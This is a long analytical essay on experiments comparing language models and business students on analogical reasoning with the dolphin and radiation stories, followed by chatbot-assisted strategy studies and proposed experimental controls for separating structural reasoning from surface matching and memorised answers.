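The models differed more in precision. With a hint, the reasoning models' precision rose to as much as 90%, close to or level with the students', and Grok 3 mini did better than the students on some comparisons. The other models generally remained less precise. Sen and colleagues say the reasoning models reached a "sweet spot", with high recall and much better precision than before.

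The article has the same problem with undefined values as the draft. It describes most models' precision as near zero when they had no hint, and it says to read a missing bar in its precision chart as zero. But most of these models also had a recall near zero, so some of them may have claimed no story at all, which would leave their precision undefined. A rise in precision from "zero" to 90% would then mean that a model had started making claims rather than stopped making bad ones. The article prints the four underlying counts only for the students without a hint and leaves the models' detailed scores to an online appendix, so its charts don't distinguish a model whose claims were always wrong from one that made no claims.

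If the figures with a hint are right, "close to human precision" understates how well the best reasoning models did. The students reached their precision by claiming few stories, and they missed most of the right ones. A model that reaches the same precision without missing any is much better at telling the stories apart. For example, suppose a model is given 16 problems that a story fits and 16 that it doesn't. If it claims the story for all of the first group and two of the second, its recall is 100% and its precision is 89%. Its $d'$ is about 2.9, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 for the students.

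However, the published accuracy figures conflict with those counts, which would give a model an accuracy of 30/32, or 94%. Sen and colleagues report that accuracy differs little between reasoning models and the others, and is broadly comparable with the students' accuracy of about 60%.

Mistral's result is even harder to explain, because its accuracy was 80% to 100% despite a precision and recall of zero. Sen and colleagues call this a statistical artefact, since a model that never selects a story is scored as correct whenever the story is wrong. Accuracy does have this weakness, but each story is wrong for only half of the problems, so a model that never selects a story should score 50% at most. Conversely, a model with perfect recall can't score below 50%. Yet many of the non-reasoning models, whose recall with a hint was 100%, have a reported accuracy between 20% and 50%. Those figures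 might come from the trials without a hint, but then the models would have had to make many wrong selections and almost no right ones.

The figures would make sense if the scoring treated a story as "right" only when the model's answer contained that story's schema. A weak model that rarely solved the problem and never claimed a story would have high accuracy, as Mistral did. A model that claimed a story every time but used its schema in only 20% to 50% of its answers would have an accuracy in that same range. This reading is consistent with the article's definition of a true positive, which requires that "the answer to the problem was indeed the causal schema from that story". It is only an inference from the published ranges, and checking it would require the counts for each model.

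If the inference is correct, the article used different methods for people and models. The students' counts depend on which problem they received, regardless of what they wrote. For the models, precision would partly measure whether they could solve the problem, and the reasoning models' strong results would partly reflect their high solution rates.

### Did the models claim stories because the hint asked for one?

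Sen and colleagues suggest that the models over-use analogies because of a *demand effect*, in which a solver does what the instructions seem to require, whether or not the problem calls for it. On this account, a model responds to the hint as if it were an instruction to produce an analogy, and uses whatever stories are available. For the general idea, they cite Gui and Toubia's 2023 paper on using language models to simulate people.

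GPT-4's results fit this explanation well. It claimed to have used a story in none of 60 opportunities without the hint and in 59 of 60 with it. On the HR problem, the hint raised its claims to have used the dolphin story from 0 of 15 to 15 of 15, but its correct solutions only from 14 to 15. The hint therefore changed what GPT-4 reported about its answers much more than whether they were correct. On the factory problem, the solution rates showed that the hint changed the answers as well.

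The instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, though. The hint said solvers could use "one of the stories", but GPT-4 nearly always used both. The task also asked for as many solutions as possible, so it was sensible to try each story in turn. Puranam and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-4 claims too many stories to avoid missing an important one. Even a model that could tell which story fitted might do this.

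A demand effect depends on the solver as well as the wording, and the eight models didn't all respond in the same way. Gemma claimed the right story every time without a hint, so the hint can't have caused those claims. The question after each task, which asked whether the model had used either story, might have prompted them instead. Mistral apparently never claimed the right story, even with a hint. The students, who saw the same hint, made 42 claims out of a possible 184.

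Even without a demand effect, a model might use the dolphin story for the factory simply because it has trouble ignoring irrelevant material in its input. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) found that advanced models matched people overall on its analogy tasks but struggled to ignore irrelevant information.

An experiment could separate these explanations by requiring solvers to name exactly one story, or by deducting points for naming the wrong one. If GPT-4 then chose correctly, its earlier behaviour would have been due to bias, whether from the hint or from the request for many solutions. If it chose correctly only half the time, it would lack the ability to match stories to problems. Trials in which neither story fits would also help. Sen and colleagues already asked the models which story was more useful, which is close to a forced choice.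 A model that used both stories could still have answered that question correctly, but the confusion matrices count only whether it claimed to have used each story.

### How precise people were

The students were precise and the September 2024 version of GPT-4 was not, if "precise" means seldom claiming a wrong story. With a hint, the students claimed the wrong story in 12 of 92 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 29 of 30. But the students claimed the right story in only 30 of 92 cases, which means that much of their restraint did not come from judging which story fitted.

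The students' claims are better evidence of judgment. With a hint, they made 42 claims, of which 30 (71%) were right. If each student claimed at most one story, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 83%, which is above the 50% expected from a coin toss but not expert performance. The best-supported difference between the students and GPT-4 is how readily they claimed a story. The data don't establish how much better the students were at recognising the right one.

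The contrast is even weaker as a general claim about people and language models. In the article's own figures, the best reasoning models match the students on precision and far exceed them on recall, which would make the models better at matching. The conflicting accuracy figures leave that result in doubt, but they don't show that the students were better. The human participants were also all business students with no stake in the outcome. Sen and colleagues recommend repeating the test with senior executives, who might be better at recognising a suitable precedent or just more willing to claim one.

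## What the wrong analogies looked like, and what managers were advised

When a solver uses the wrong story, the answer shows what the solver thought the story and the problem had in common. Sen and colleagues picked out the responses in the hint condition that applied the dolphin story to the factory or the radiation story to the training programme. They sorted these misapplied analogies into two kinds. In a *surface error*, the solver carries over an object, a word or a setting. In a *structural error*, the solver carries over a pattern of causes that does not solve the problem.

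| | Surface error | Structural error |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin story applied to the factory | A transport idea inspired by sea creatures | The manager heard about traffic only from drivers who were late, and supplies were never short |
| Radiation story applied to the HR problem | "Targeted beams" become "targeted training programs" | Doctors split one beam into several, so one size does not fit all and each department needs its own training |

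The surface error in the HR problem depends on the word "targeted". Clarke's beams are targeted because they all point at one spot, while the training would be targeted because only some staff would get it. The structural error depends on a shared relation instead. One strong beam damages tissue that it should spare, just as one programme for everybody harms staff whom it doesn't suit. Neither analogy involves the people missing from the trial's average, who are central to the survivorship schema.

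In the 2025 draft, which covered only GPT-4, Puranam and colleagues attributed the great majority of the model's false analogies to surface similarity. They wrote that students' errors more often came from transferring a causal schema that didn't fit. In the 2026 article, by contrast, structural errors made up 50% to 100% of the reasoning models' misapplied analogies, even on the HR problem. For the students and most of the other models, surface errors made up as much as 80% of errors on the HR problem but only 10% to 50% on the factory problem. If every error was either surface or structural, at least half of the errors on the factory problem were structural, even for models without the extra reasoning training.

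### One answer, two labels

Some of this change may come from how errors were coded rather than from the newer models. Puranam and colleagues quote a GPT-4 answer to the HR problem as an example of a surface error. GPT-4 wrote that one-size-fits-all radiation can harm healthy tissue, and that a blanket training programme might likewise be a poor choice. Sen and colleagues use almost the same inference as their main example of a structural error.

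The draft's example of a student's structural error is also very close to GPT-4's answer. The student wrote that a strong beam cures the tumour but damages the tissue around it, and that the training likewise helped one part of the company and hurt the rest. Puranam and colleagues classed GPT-4's answer as a surface error and the student's as a structural one, which weakens their contrast between superficial models and people who misjudge deeper causes. GPT-4's answer even included letting staff whom the training wouldn't help opt out of the trial, which is most of the intended solution.

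The one-size-fits-all idea isn't clearly wrong, either. It explains why productivity fell once the training became compulsory, though not why the trial's success was misleading. In the problem, the trial taught marketing staff agile methods for marketing, so a reader could reasonably conclude that other departments needed something else. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that real analogies fit to varying degrees, and that they scored them as right or wrong to keep the comparison manageable.

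### How much 82 responses can show

Sen and colleagues found 84 misapplied analogies among the 256 model responses with a hint, and could code 82 of them. The 84 errors average about five for each pairing of model and problem, but they were probably spread unevenly. If GPT-4 misused a story as often as it had in the draft, it would account for more than a third of them.

A figure of 100% may therefore rest on five responses or fewer. If all five of a model's errors were structural, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 48% to 100%. If three of the five were, it would run from 15% to 95%. Both intervals assume that responses are independent, but repeated runs of one model are not. The students' percentages are just as uncertain, because students with a hint claimed the wrong story only 12 times, six on each problem.

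The coders' judgment adds more uncertainty, because Sen and colleagues sorted the errors by hand and the article doesn't report how often the coders agreed. In a better test, coders would sort the answers from both versions by a single written rule, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one.

The responses include a few clear structural errors, which are enough to reject the claim that language models go wrong only by matching surface features. They can't establish how common such errors are, or whether the training of reasoning models causes them.

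The label also doesn't show how a model reached its answer. "One size does not fit all" is common management advice, and a model could have produced it first and attached the radiation story afterwards. In the draft, one GPT-4 answer recommended a distribution centre outside the city and said the idea was inspired by the sailors' survival stories. Puranam and colleagues coded this as a structural error, although nothing in the dolphin story resembles a distribution centre.

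### Models propose, people select

Because the models had high recall and the students had higher precision, Sen and colleagues suggest that models generate many candidate analogies and managers decide which ones fit. To help managers decide, companies could show the causal structure of each analogy as a diagram and train managers to compare structures.

They also want the balance to depend on how much harm errors would do. In a fast-moving crisis, missing a good analogy may be worse than following up a bad one, so managers might rely more on models. Before a major, irreversible investment, human filtering should dominate. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to the journal issue that contains the study, divides the work the same way, with AI finding analogies and people judging their relevance. Sen and colleagues mention one alternative, meant to preserve managers' own skill at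 retrieval, in which people and models search separately and then compare their results.

The advice addresses a real weakness, since people often fail to think of a useful source on their own. But the students' precision was measured on analogies they chose themselves, whereas managers would be judging a model's suggestions, each with a fluent argument attached. Sen and colleagues say they did not investigate this, but they name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, as one possible problem.

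A simple calculation shows what is missing. Suppose that a student considers each story with probability $r$. Having considered it, the student accepts it with probability $h$ if it fits and $f$ if it doesn't. The experiment measured only the products, which for the radiation story with a hint were

$$r h = 0.26 \qquad r f = 0.13$$

If a model shows students every story, $r$ rises to 1 and recall rises to $h$, which could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. If the students had already considered the story every time and usually rejected it, $h$ is 0.26 and the model doesn't improve their recall. If they had considered it only 40% of the time, $h$ is 0.65 and the model would more than double their recall.

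In that second case $f$ is 0.33, so the students would also accept more wrong analogies. If one of ten candidates fits, a manager with these rates would accept it 65% of the time and would also accept, on average, about three wrong ones. Choosing only the best candidate would avoid accepting several wrong ones, but the experiment didn't measure how well people rank analogies.

Another GPT-4 answer in the draft drew on the dolphins to propose underwater drones for carrying goods. Most managers would notice something odd about that, but a coherent argument for separate training in each department is harder to reject. If reasoning models make mostly structural errors, their suggestions will be harder to check, even if there are fewer errors to catch.

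The advice about irreversible decisions also asks a lot of human judgment. Let $B$ be the gain from following an analogy that fits and $C$ the loss from following one that doesn't. If an analogy has probability $p$ of fitting, following it pays off on average only when

$$pB > (1-p)C \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If the loss is ten times the gain, $p$ must be above 91%. The students' precision with a hint was 67% to 75%, so their approval would not have justified such an investment. A manager would need further evidence about the target itself.

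### When people had a chatbot to help

Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with analogies, but two experiments gave people with business experience a chatbot for a strategic task. The first, reported in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026), had 348 participants who had held responsibility for business strategy. They watched pitch videos for two crowdfunded products, a water filter bottle and a charging device for power sockets, then listed the strengths and weaknesses of each and predicted which would do better. The bottle had raised its money, reached its backers on time and gone on general sale, while the charging device had done none of these.

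Some participants worked alone, and others had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that was given transcripts of the videos and instructed to suggest strengths and weaknesses. Some in each group had only three minutes per product.

| | No time limit, alone | No time limit, chatbot | Time limit, alone | Time limit, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories considered, both products | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
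| Points per category | 2.39 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| Chose the right product | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

The chatbot made people's lists broader and shallower. It had no statistically significant effect on their predictions, but the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Across both time conditions, 65% of chatbot users chose correctly, compared with 58% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 3 percentage points worse to 18 better. The experiment also used only one pair of products, so everyone in effect answered the same question.

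Kanis and her co-authors excluded 62 of their 410 recruits for reasons such as misunderstanding the task or not using the chatbot. This left 71 people in the group with a chatbot and a time limit, compared with 105 in the group with a time limit alone. The chatbot group may therefore have lost more of the people who were struggling, which would be survivorship bias.

Chatbot users also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their lists. They remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. This is a concern for any plan in which people check a model's suggestions against their own understanding of a business.

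Camuffo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found clearer benefits. They asked 976 managers to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan alone and then revised it in one of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with a system named Aristotle. Aristotle used three GPT-4o agents. One generated theories of how the business would create value, another coached the manager, and the third passed each request to one of the other two. Two experts rated the original and revised plans without knowing which managers had received help.

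The following changes are relative to managers who revised without AI:

| | GPT-4o chat | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Managers' confidence in their plan (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Managers' estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |

Ordinary GPT-4o improved managers' plans and Aristotle on average did not, but managers' confidence rose about equally with both. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether the help had worked, and managers would need a better guide when choosing among a model's analogies. Aristotle did improve the plans of experienced managers, without inflating their confidence. Among the most highly educated participants, such as those with doctorates, confidence rose but plans did not improve to match. These subgroup results come from an experiment that Camuffo and colleagues call exploratory,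 but they support repeating the two-story test with senior executives.

Both experiments used 2024 versions of GPT-4o. Stronger models should offer better suggestions, but that alone would not make people better at judging the suggestions.

To measure that judgment, experimenters need to include advice they know is bad. Rebholz (2025) did this in a pricing game where 107 players competed as sellers and received price recommendations from an algorithm, some of them biased upwards towards collusion. A similar test for analogies would give managers a model's proposals, when experimenters already know which are good, and count how many good and bad ones the managers accepted.

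### Could models do the selecting?

The proposed division of labour assumes that people select better than models do, but in the article's own figures the best reasoning models came close to the students' precision or matched it. Even before those models, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors, based on evidence from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition.

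Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, studied language models as judges rather than advisers. They had several models rank 60 AI-generated business plans and 60 that people had entered in a competition, then compared the rankings with those of human experts. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts'.

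Agreement with experts doesn't show that either ranking predicted success. Combining evaluations also removes only errors that differ between them. GPT-4 claimed both stories in almost every run with a hint, so pooling those runs would have produced the same wrong claims. Using several models would help if they made different mistakes, but the one-size-fits-all answer recurred among the reasoning models, so a vote among them might well have selected it.

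## Controls that separate structural reasoning from surface matching and recall

A language model that reads the radiation story and then proposes supplying the factory by several routes at once could have reached that answer in three ways. It may have remembered the solution because its training text contained this problem or a very similar one. It may have matched words, picking the story that sounded most like the problem and copying what the people in it did. Or it may have matched structure, lining up the causes in the story with the causes in the problem. Only the third way is analogy as Gentner defines it.

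A control changes the experiment so that structural reasoning, surface matching and recall would produce different results. The table lists the main controls and shows which ones Sen and colleagues used in their two-story study.

| Control | What it can rule out | In the two-story study? |
|---|---|---|
| No story at all | Remembered solution | No |
| An irrelevant story on its own | Remembered solution, or a benefit from any extra text | No |
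| Surface and structure varied separately | Shared words | In part, for the factory problem |
| Material newer than the model's training text | Remembered solution | In part: only the radiation story was old |
| Reworded stories or problems | Shared words, remembered wording | No |
| Reordered stories | A preference for the first or last story | For students; not stated for models |
| Trials where no story fits | Using any story that is available | No |
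| Removing or altering the source | Remembered solution, false reports of use | No |

### Taking the story away

A baseline group gets the problem without any story. If this group does as well as the others, the story made no difference, and solvers either remembered the answer or worked it out from the problem alone.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, used such a baseline in an ordinary psychology course. Some sections had a textbook that explained Duncker's radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, 21 students from those sections came to a laboratory and received a problem about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass, while a weak one would do nothing. Nobody mentioned the course, yet 81% of the students suggested aiming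 several weak lasers from different directions. Only one of ten students whose textbooks left out the radiation problem suggested this.

The baseline also allows a simple correction. Let $P_0$ be the solution rate without a story and $P_1$ the rate with one. If everyone who would have succeeded anyway still succeeds, the share of the remaining solvers whom the story helped is

$$\frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - P_0} = \frac{0.81 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} \approx 0.79$$

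GPT-4 explained the HR problem correctly in 14 of 15 runs when given the dolphin story without a hint, so its $P_1$ was 0.93. But its $P_0$, the success rate without the story, is unknown, so the story could have helped in anywhere from zero to 93% of runs.

A story can also help for reasons unrelated to its content, for example by showing that a clever solution exists, so experimenters often give another group an irrelevant story. *Relevant or Random* (2024) had language models write their own worked examples before answering a question. Random examples helped about as much as relevant ones, and sometimes more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, random examples about biology improved performance by 4%. The accuracy of the examples mattered more than their relevance. A model that does better after reading a story therefore hasn't necessarily used the analogy.

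### Varying surface and structure separately

If a story resembles a problem in both its objects and its causes, researchers can't tell which resemblance the solver used. In a second experiment, Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of the light-bulb story, this time with its solution, and used the radiation problem as the target. They changed the surface by replacing the laser, which resembles an X-ray, with ultrasound. They changed the structure by altering the reason for using several beams. In two versions, a strong beam would break the glass, just as strong rays would harm healthy tissue. In the other two, the glass was in no danger, but the laboratory had no machine strong enough.

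Sixty-two students each read one version and then tried the radiation problem, first without a hint and then with one.

| Version of the story | Solved before the hint | Solved in total | Said they had tried to use the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% | 88% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% | 56% |
| Laser, weak machines | 33% | 60% | 40% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% | 13% |

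Before the hint, the two kinds of similarity mattered about equally. After the hint, the choice of laser or ultrasound made almost no difference (68% against 64%), but the reason for splitting the beam still mattered (78% against 54%). Both surface and structural similarity helped people think of the story, and structural similarity also helped them use it.

All four versions of the story ended with the same solution, several weak beams from different directions. People who merely copied that solution would have done equally well with every version, so the difference after the hint is good evidence that people used the causal structure. But part of the difference may have arisen because some readers never stored the detail they needed. Only 30% mentioned the different directions in their summaries when the machines were weak, compared with 66% when the glass was fragile.

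Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) separated memory from judgment more completely in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*. Their students read 32 short stories. About a week later, they read new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at Karla, an old hawk, and misses. She sees that he wants feathers for his arrows and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The new stories varied the characters and the plot independently. One replaced the hawk with an eagle, and another was about a country that sells computers to the neighbour that attacked it. In the versions with a different plot, the gift comes before the attack.

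The percentages below come from 36 students. The ratings come from a separate group, who judged how well they could predict one story from the other.

| New story | Recalled the original | Soundness of the match (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar characters, same plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Similar characters, different plot | 53% | 2.70 |
| Different characters, same plot | 12% | 4.16 |
| Different characters, different plot | 9% | 2.58 |

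The students' recall depended almost entirely on the characters, but their judgments of soundness depended on the plot. In a further experiment, people could use the relations to choose between possible matches, so the students had not simply forgotten the plots.

Holyoak and Koh found that structure also helps retrieval. Gentner and colleagues suggest that people solving a problem may think of useless stories and discard them without saying so, which would make their retrieval look more structural than it is. Gentner notes in the 2025 encyclopedia entry that researchers have since disputed the general claim that retrieval follows surface features.

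*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 set of story problems, Analogical Reasoning over Narratives, on which language models did well when surface similarity and shared structure favored the same answer. They struggled when the analogy was not apparent on the surface. Experimenters can also measure the surface cue directly. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares the embedding of each source story with those of a true and a false analogue. If the true analogue is closer, a program that measures only overall similarity will get the answer right, so a model's success on that item is weak evidence of structural reasoning.

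In the two-story study, surface and structure conflict for only one of the two problems, the factory problem. It shares a seaside setting and the word "marine" with the dolphin story, which is the wrong match. But it also shares the phrase "delicate balance" with the radiation story, so it isn't clear which story a solver that matched words would choose. The HR problem has little surface similarity to either story.

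### Contamination

*Contamination* means that the model's training data included the test material or something close to it. People may also have seen a problem before, so Holyoak and Koh asked participants whether they already knew the radiation problem and discarded the results of one who did. Experimenters can't rely on a model to answer that question correctly, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for anyone else to check.

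The radiation problem has been in print for decades, including in the 1981 textbook that Holyoak and Koh's students used. Puranam and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 was more likely to have encountered it than the dolphin story, which they wrote for the study. GPT-4 rated the radiation story easier to understand, whereas the students found the dolphin story easier. Puranam and colleagues suggest that familiarity may partly explain the model's rating.

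Prior exposure to the radiation story is a limited concern because the story was a source, and its solution was in the model's input anyway. Contamination would be a bigger problem if the training text contained the solution to the factory problem, but that problem was new, and GPT-4 solved it only once in 15 runs without a hint. Training on many texts about converging forces could still have made the schema easier to apply, much as reading two such stories helps people.

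The standard precaution against recall is to write new test material after the model's training cutoff. Any repeat of the two-story study now needs this, because the May 2025 draft includes both stories, both problems and the correct pairings, so the answers may be in the training data of models with later cutoffs.

However, rewording a problem doesn't necessarily make it new. If a survivorship exercise were changed to be about a gym instead of a training programme, a model could still give the textbook explanation. Experimenters would need a no-story baseline to find out how often it does.

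### Changing the words

Experimenters can paraphrase the stories in a problem or change their order while keeping the problem's structure. The answer should then stay the same. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the order of the answers affected GPT models but not people.

Experimenters can also do the opposite by changing a few words so that the structure changes and the old answer becomes wrong. Suppose the company in the HR problem had picked the trial's participants at random and required all of them to finish. The 23% average would then include everyone who started, and survivorship bias could no longer explain it. A better explanation might be that the training suited marketing staff but not other departments. A solver that still blamed survivorship bias would be answering the familiar problem instead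 of the altered one.

Schröder and colleagues made changes of this kind in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took 30 short descriptions of good or bad deeds from an earlier study, in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had closely matched people's, and altered a few words in each. They then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. Three of the changes show the method:

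| Original and altered description | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its *owner* / *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Set traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original set, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered set. These figures come from the August 2025 version of the paper, which Schröder and colleagues revised in October 2026. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for CENTAUR.

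The drop in correlation somewhat exaggerates the effect. Nearly all the original deeds were clearly good or clearly bad, so a rater that could only tell good from bad would have matched people almost perfectly. People gave many of the altered deeds middling ratings, which are harder to match. The sizes of the shifts are better evidence because they measure how much each rater responded to the change. The instructions also stated that strange wordings were not errors, so the models had no good reason to ignore those wordings.

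Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning. This describes the two GPT models well but Llama and CENTAUR less well, since their ratings changed more and still correlated with people's after the rewording. None of the four was a reasoning model, and all are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

Models can agree with people's judgments and still differ from them in other ways. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who either reports fraudulent billing or stays silent. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but they described whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile. A large study described in The Decoder's *Making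 AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* found that training models as assistants makes them less like people, and that the effect grows with each generation. A newer model could therefore become better at analogy without reasoning as people do.

### Altering the source instead of asking about it

The precision and recall figures in the two-story study are based on solvers' reports, and GPT-4's reports changed with the hint even when its solutions hardly changed. People's reports are imperfect too. In Holyoak and Koh's experiment, 88% of those who read the closest version said they had tried to use it, but only 69% had solved the problem by then.

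Researchers call such reports *self-explanations* and have studied how reliable they are. One way to check them is to change a single detail of the question. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. If a model calls this generous but changes its answer when the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the secrecy evidently affected the answer, and an explanation that doesn't mention it is incomplete. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model instead proposes an edit that would reverse its answer, and the researchers make the edit to see whether the answer reverses.

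Researchers disagree about how far to trust models' explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends them because they help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. Both could be right, because an explanation can help predict behaviour without describing the process that produced it. A model's claim to have used the radiation story is therefore some evidence that it did, but experimenters can test the claim directly.

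The simplest test would remove the radiation story and keep everything else, including the hint. With the story, GPT-4 solved the factory problem in all 15 hinted runs. If it still did so without the story, its statements that it had relied on the story would be wrong. If it solved the problem in only about one run in 15, the story must have mattered.

Altering the story would be an even better test. Suppose Dr. Clarke succeeded by giving the radiation in small daily doses, because healthy tissue recovered overnight and the tumour did not. A solver borrowing from this version would suggest spreading the factory's deliveries over time, whereas one relying on the well-known solution would still suggest several routes. The 1980 experiments with the fortress story produced this kind of evidence in people when some participants carried over the unhelpful idea of sending the army down one road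 in stages.

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so one answer before a change and one after it are not enough to show the change's effect. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that even removing a comma can alter an answer. Experimenters would have to compare solution rates over many runs and include trivial edits to see how much the rates move when nothing important has changed.

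Including trials in which neither story fits, and allowing "neither" as an answer, would show whether a solver can reject a tempting story. In the two-story study, every problem had a fitting story, so rejecting both was never correct. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies* requires the model to answer with only "Story A" or "Story B", which prevents it from claiming both but also from rejecting both.

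### Making the comparison fair

Even with all of these controls, a difference in scores between people and models might come from their working conditions. The students in the two-story study were new to strategy, had a time limit and worked from memory. Letting people keep the stories in front of them and take as long as they liked would remove the last two handicaps.

Recruiting experienced people would address the third and could change the results. Gentner and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Laura Novick in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often thought first of problems that only looked similar, although the experts rejected them sooner.

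The same task can also measure different things in people and models. For example, a story that tests a student's memory may test a model's ability to ignore irrelevant text. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, and concluded that tests designed for people need adapting before they are used on models.

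Repeated runs of one model are another difficulty, because they are not independent. If the aim is to learn how a model handles problems of a certain kind, $n$ runs on a single problem are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent problems, where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs on the same problem. If $\rho$ is 0.8, for instance, 16 runs are worth about 1.2 problems. GPT-4's results in the draft were nearly all-or-nothing (1, 14, 15 and 15 successes out of 15), which suggests a high correlation. Giving a model 16 different pairs of stories and problems once each would be much more informative than giving it one pair 16 times.

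Human studies have the same weakness. Gentner and colleagues complained in 1993 that much of the research used just one to four stories. They used 18 to 20 sets of stories and checked that their main results held across stories as well as across people.

Finally, people's and models' answers need the same grader. If the grader looks for a schema's key ideas, as GPT-5 did, an answer that merely retold the radiation story might score well without solving the factory's problem. To prevent this, experimenters could delete any mention of the stories, mix the two sets of answers, and have human graders check a sample without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each answer.

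### A complete design

This example combines the main controls. A museum has to dry the damp wooden core of a painted statue. One strong heat lamp would crack the paint on the side it faced, and one weak lamp would never dry the core. The solution is to place several weak lamps around the statue. Each solver reads one of four stories, or none, before trying the problem.

- **Similar surface and structure:** a library dries the inside of an old book with several weak lamps, because one strong lamp would scorch the cover.
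- **Similar structure only:** a town fills its central cistern through several narrow pipes, because the full flow would burst any one of them.
- **Similar surface only:** a library freezes a damp book until a specialist can treat it.
- **Neither:** a baker shortens the morning queue by taking orders the day before.

The table gives the percentage of solvers who would suggest several weak lamps if only one of the rival explanations were true. The numbers are invented for illustration.

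| Story | Remembered solution | Shared words | Shared structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book dried with lamps | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Cistern filled through pipes | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Frozen book | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Baker's orders | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| No story | 80% | 10% | 10% |

An experiment that used only the story of the book dried with lamps could not distinguish between the explanations, since they all predict 80%. The no-story group shows whether a solver already knows the answer. The cistern story has the right causes but none of the museum's objects, so it shows whether a solver relies on shared structure or shared words. The frozen book story might even make a solver that matches words do worse than it would with no story, by leading it to suggest freezing the statue.

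A solver that only matched words would still appear sensitive to structure on average, scoring 45% on the two stories with the right structure and 7.5% on the other two. A better test of structural reasoning is to compare the cistern and the baker, where shared words can't help. The nearest equivalent in Holyoak and Koh's data is the pair of ultrasound stories, where 81% of participants solved the problem in total when the structure matched and 47% when it did not.

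Real solvers will probably show a mixture. Suppose a model solves the problem 40% of the time with no story, 40% with the baker story and 70% with the cistern story. The model often finds the solution unaided, but by the earlier correction, the cistern story helped in half of the cases where it would otherwise have failed ((70 − 40)/(100 − 40)).

Experimenters could then rewrite the cistern story so that the town reinforces one large pipe to carry the full flow. A solver that uses the story's structure should now suggest shielding the paint and using one strong lamp. If it keeps suggesting several weak lamps, it is probably not using the story.

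In a test of matching, solvers would read the cistern and frozen-book stories together and say which one helps, with "neither" as an option. Solvers who match on shared words would tend to choose the frozen book, even though the cistern story shares the problem's structure. On other trials, solvers would read the frozen-book and baker stories, and the right answer would be "neither".

The statue problem alone would not be enough, so the experiment might use 20 problems, each with its own four stories. Each person would see every problem once, with the type of story rotated from person to person. Each model would see every pairing of problem and story in several separate runs, which the experimenters would average before comparing problems. With 20 problems, the standard error of a model's solution rate is at most about 11 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the 70-point gap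 between the cistern and baker stories in the table, but not a gap of 10 points.

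## Altered puzzles and reworded stories

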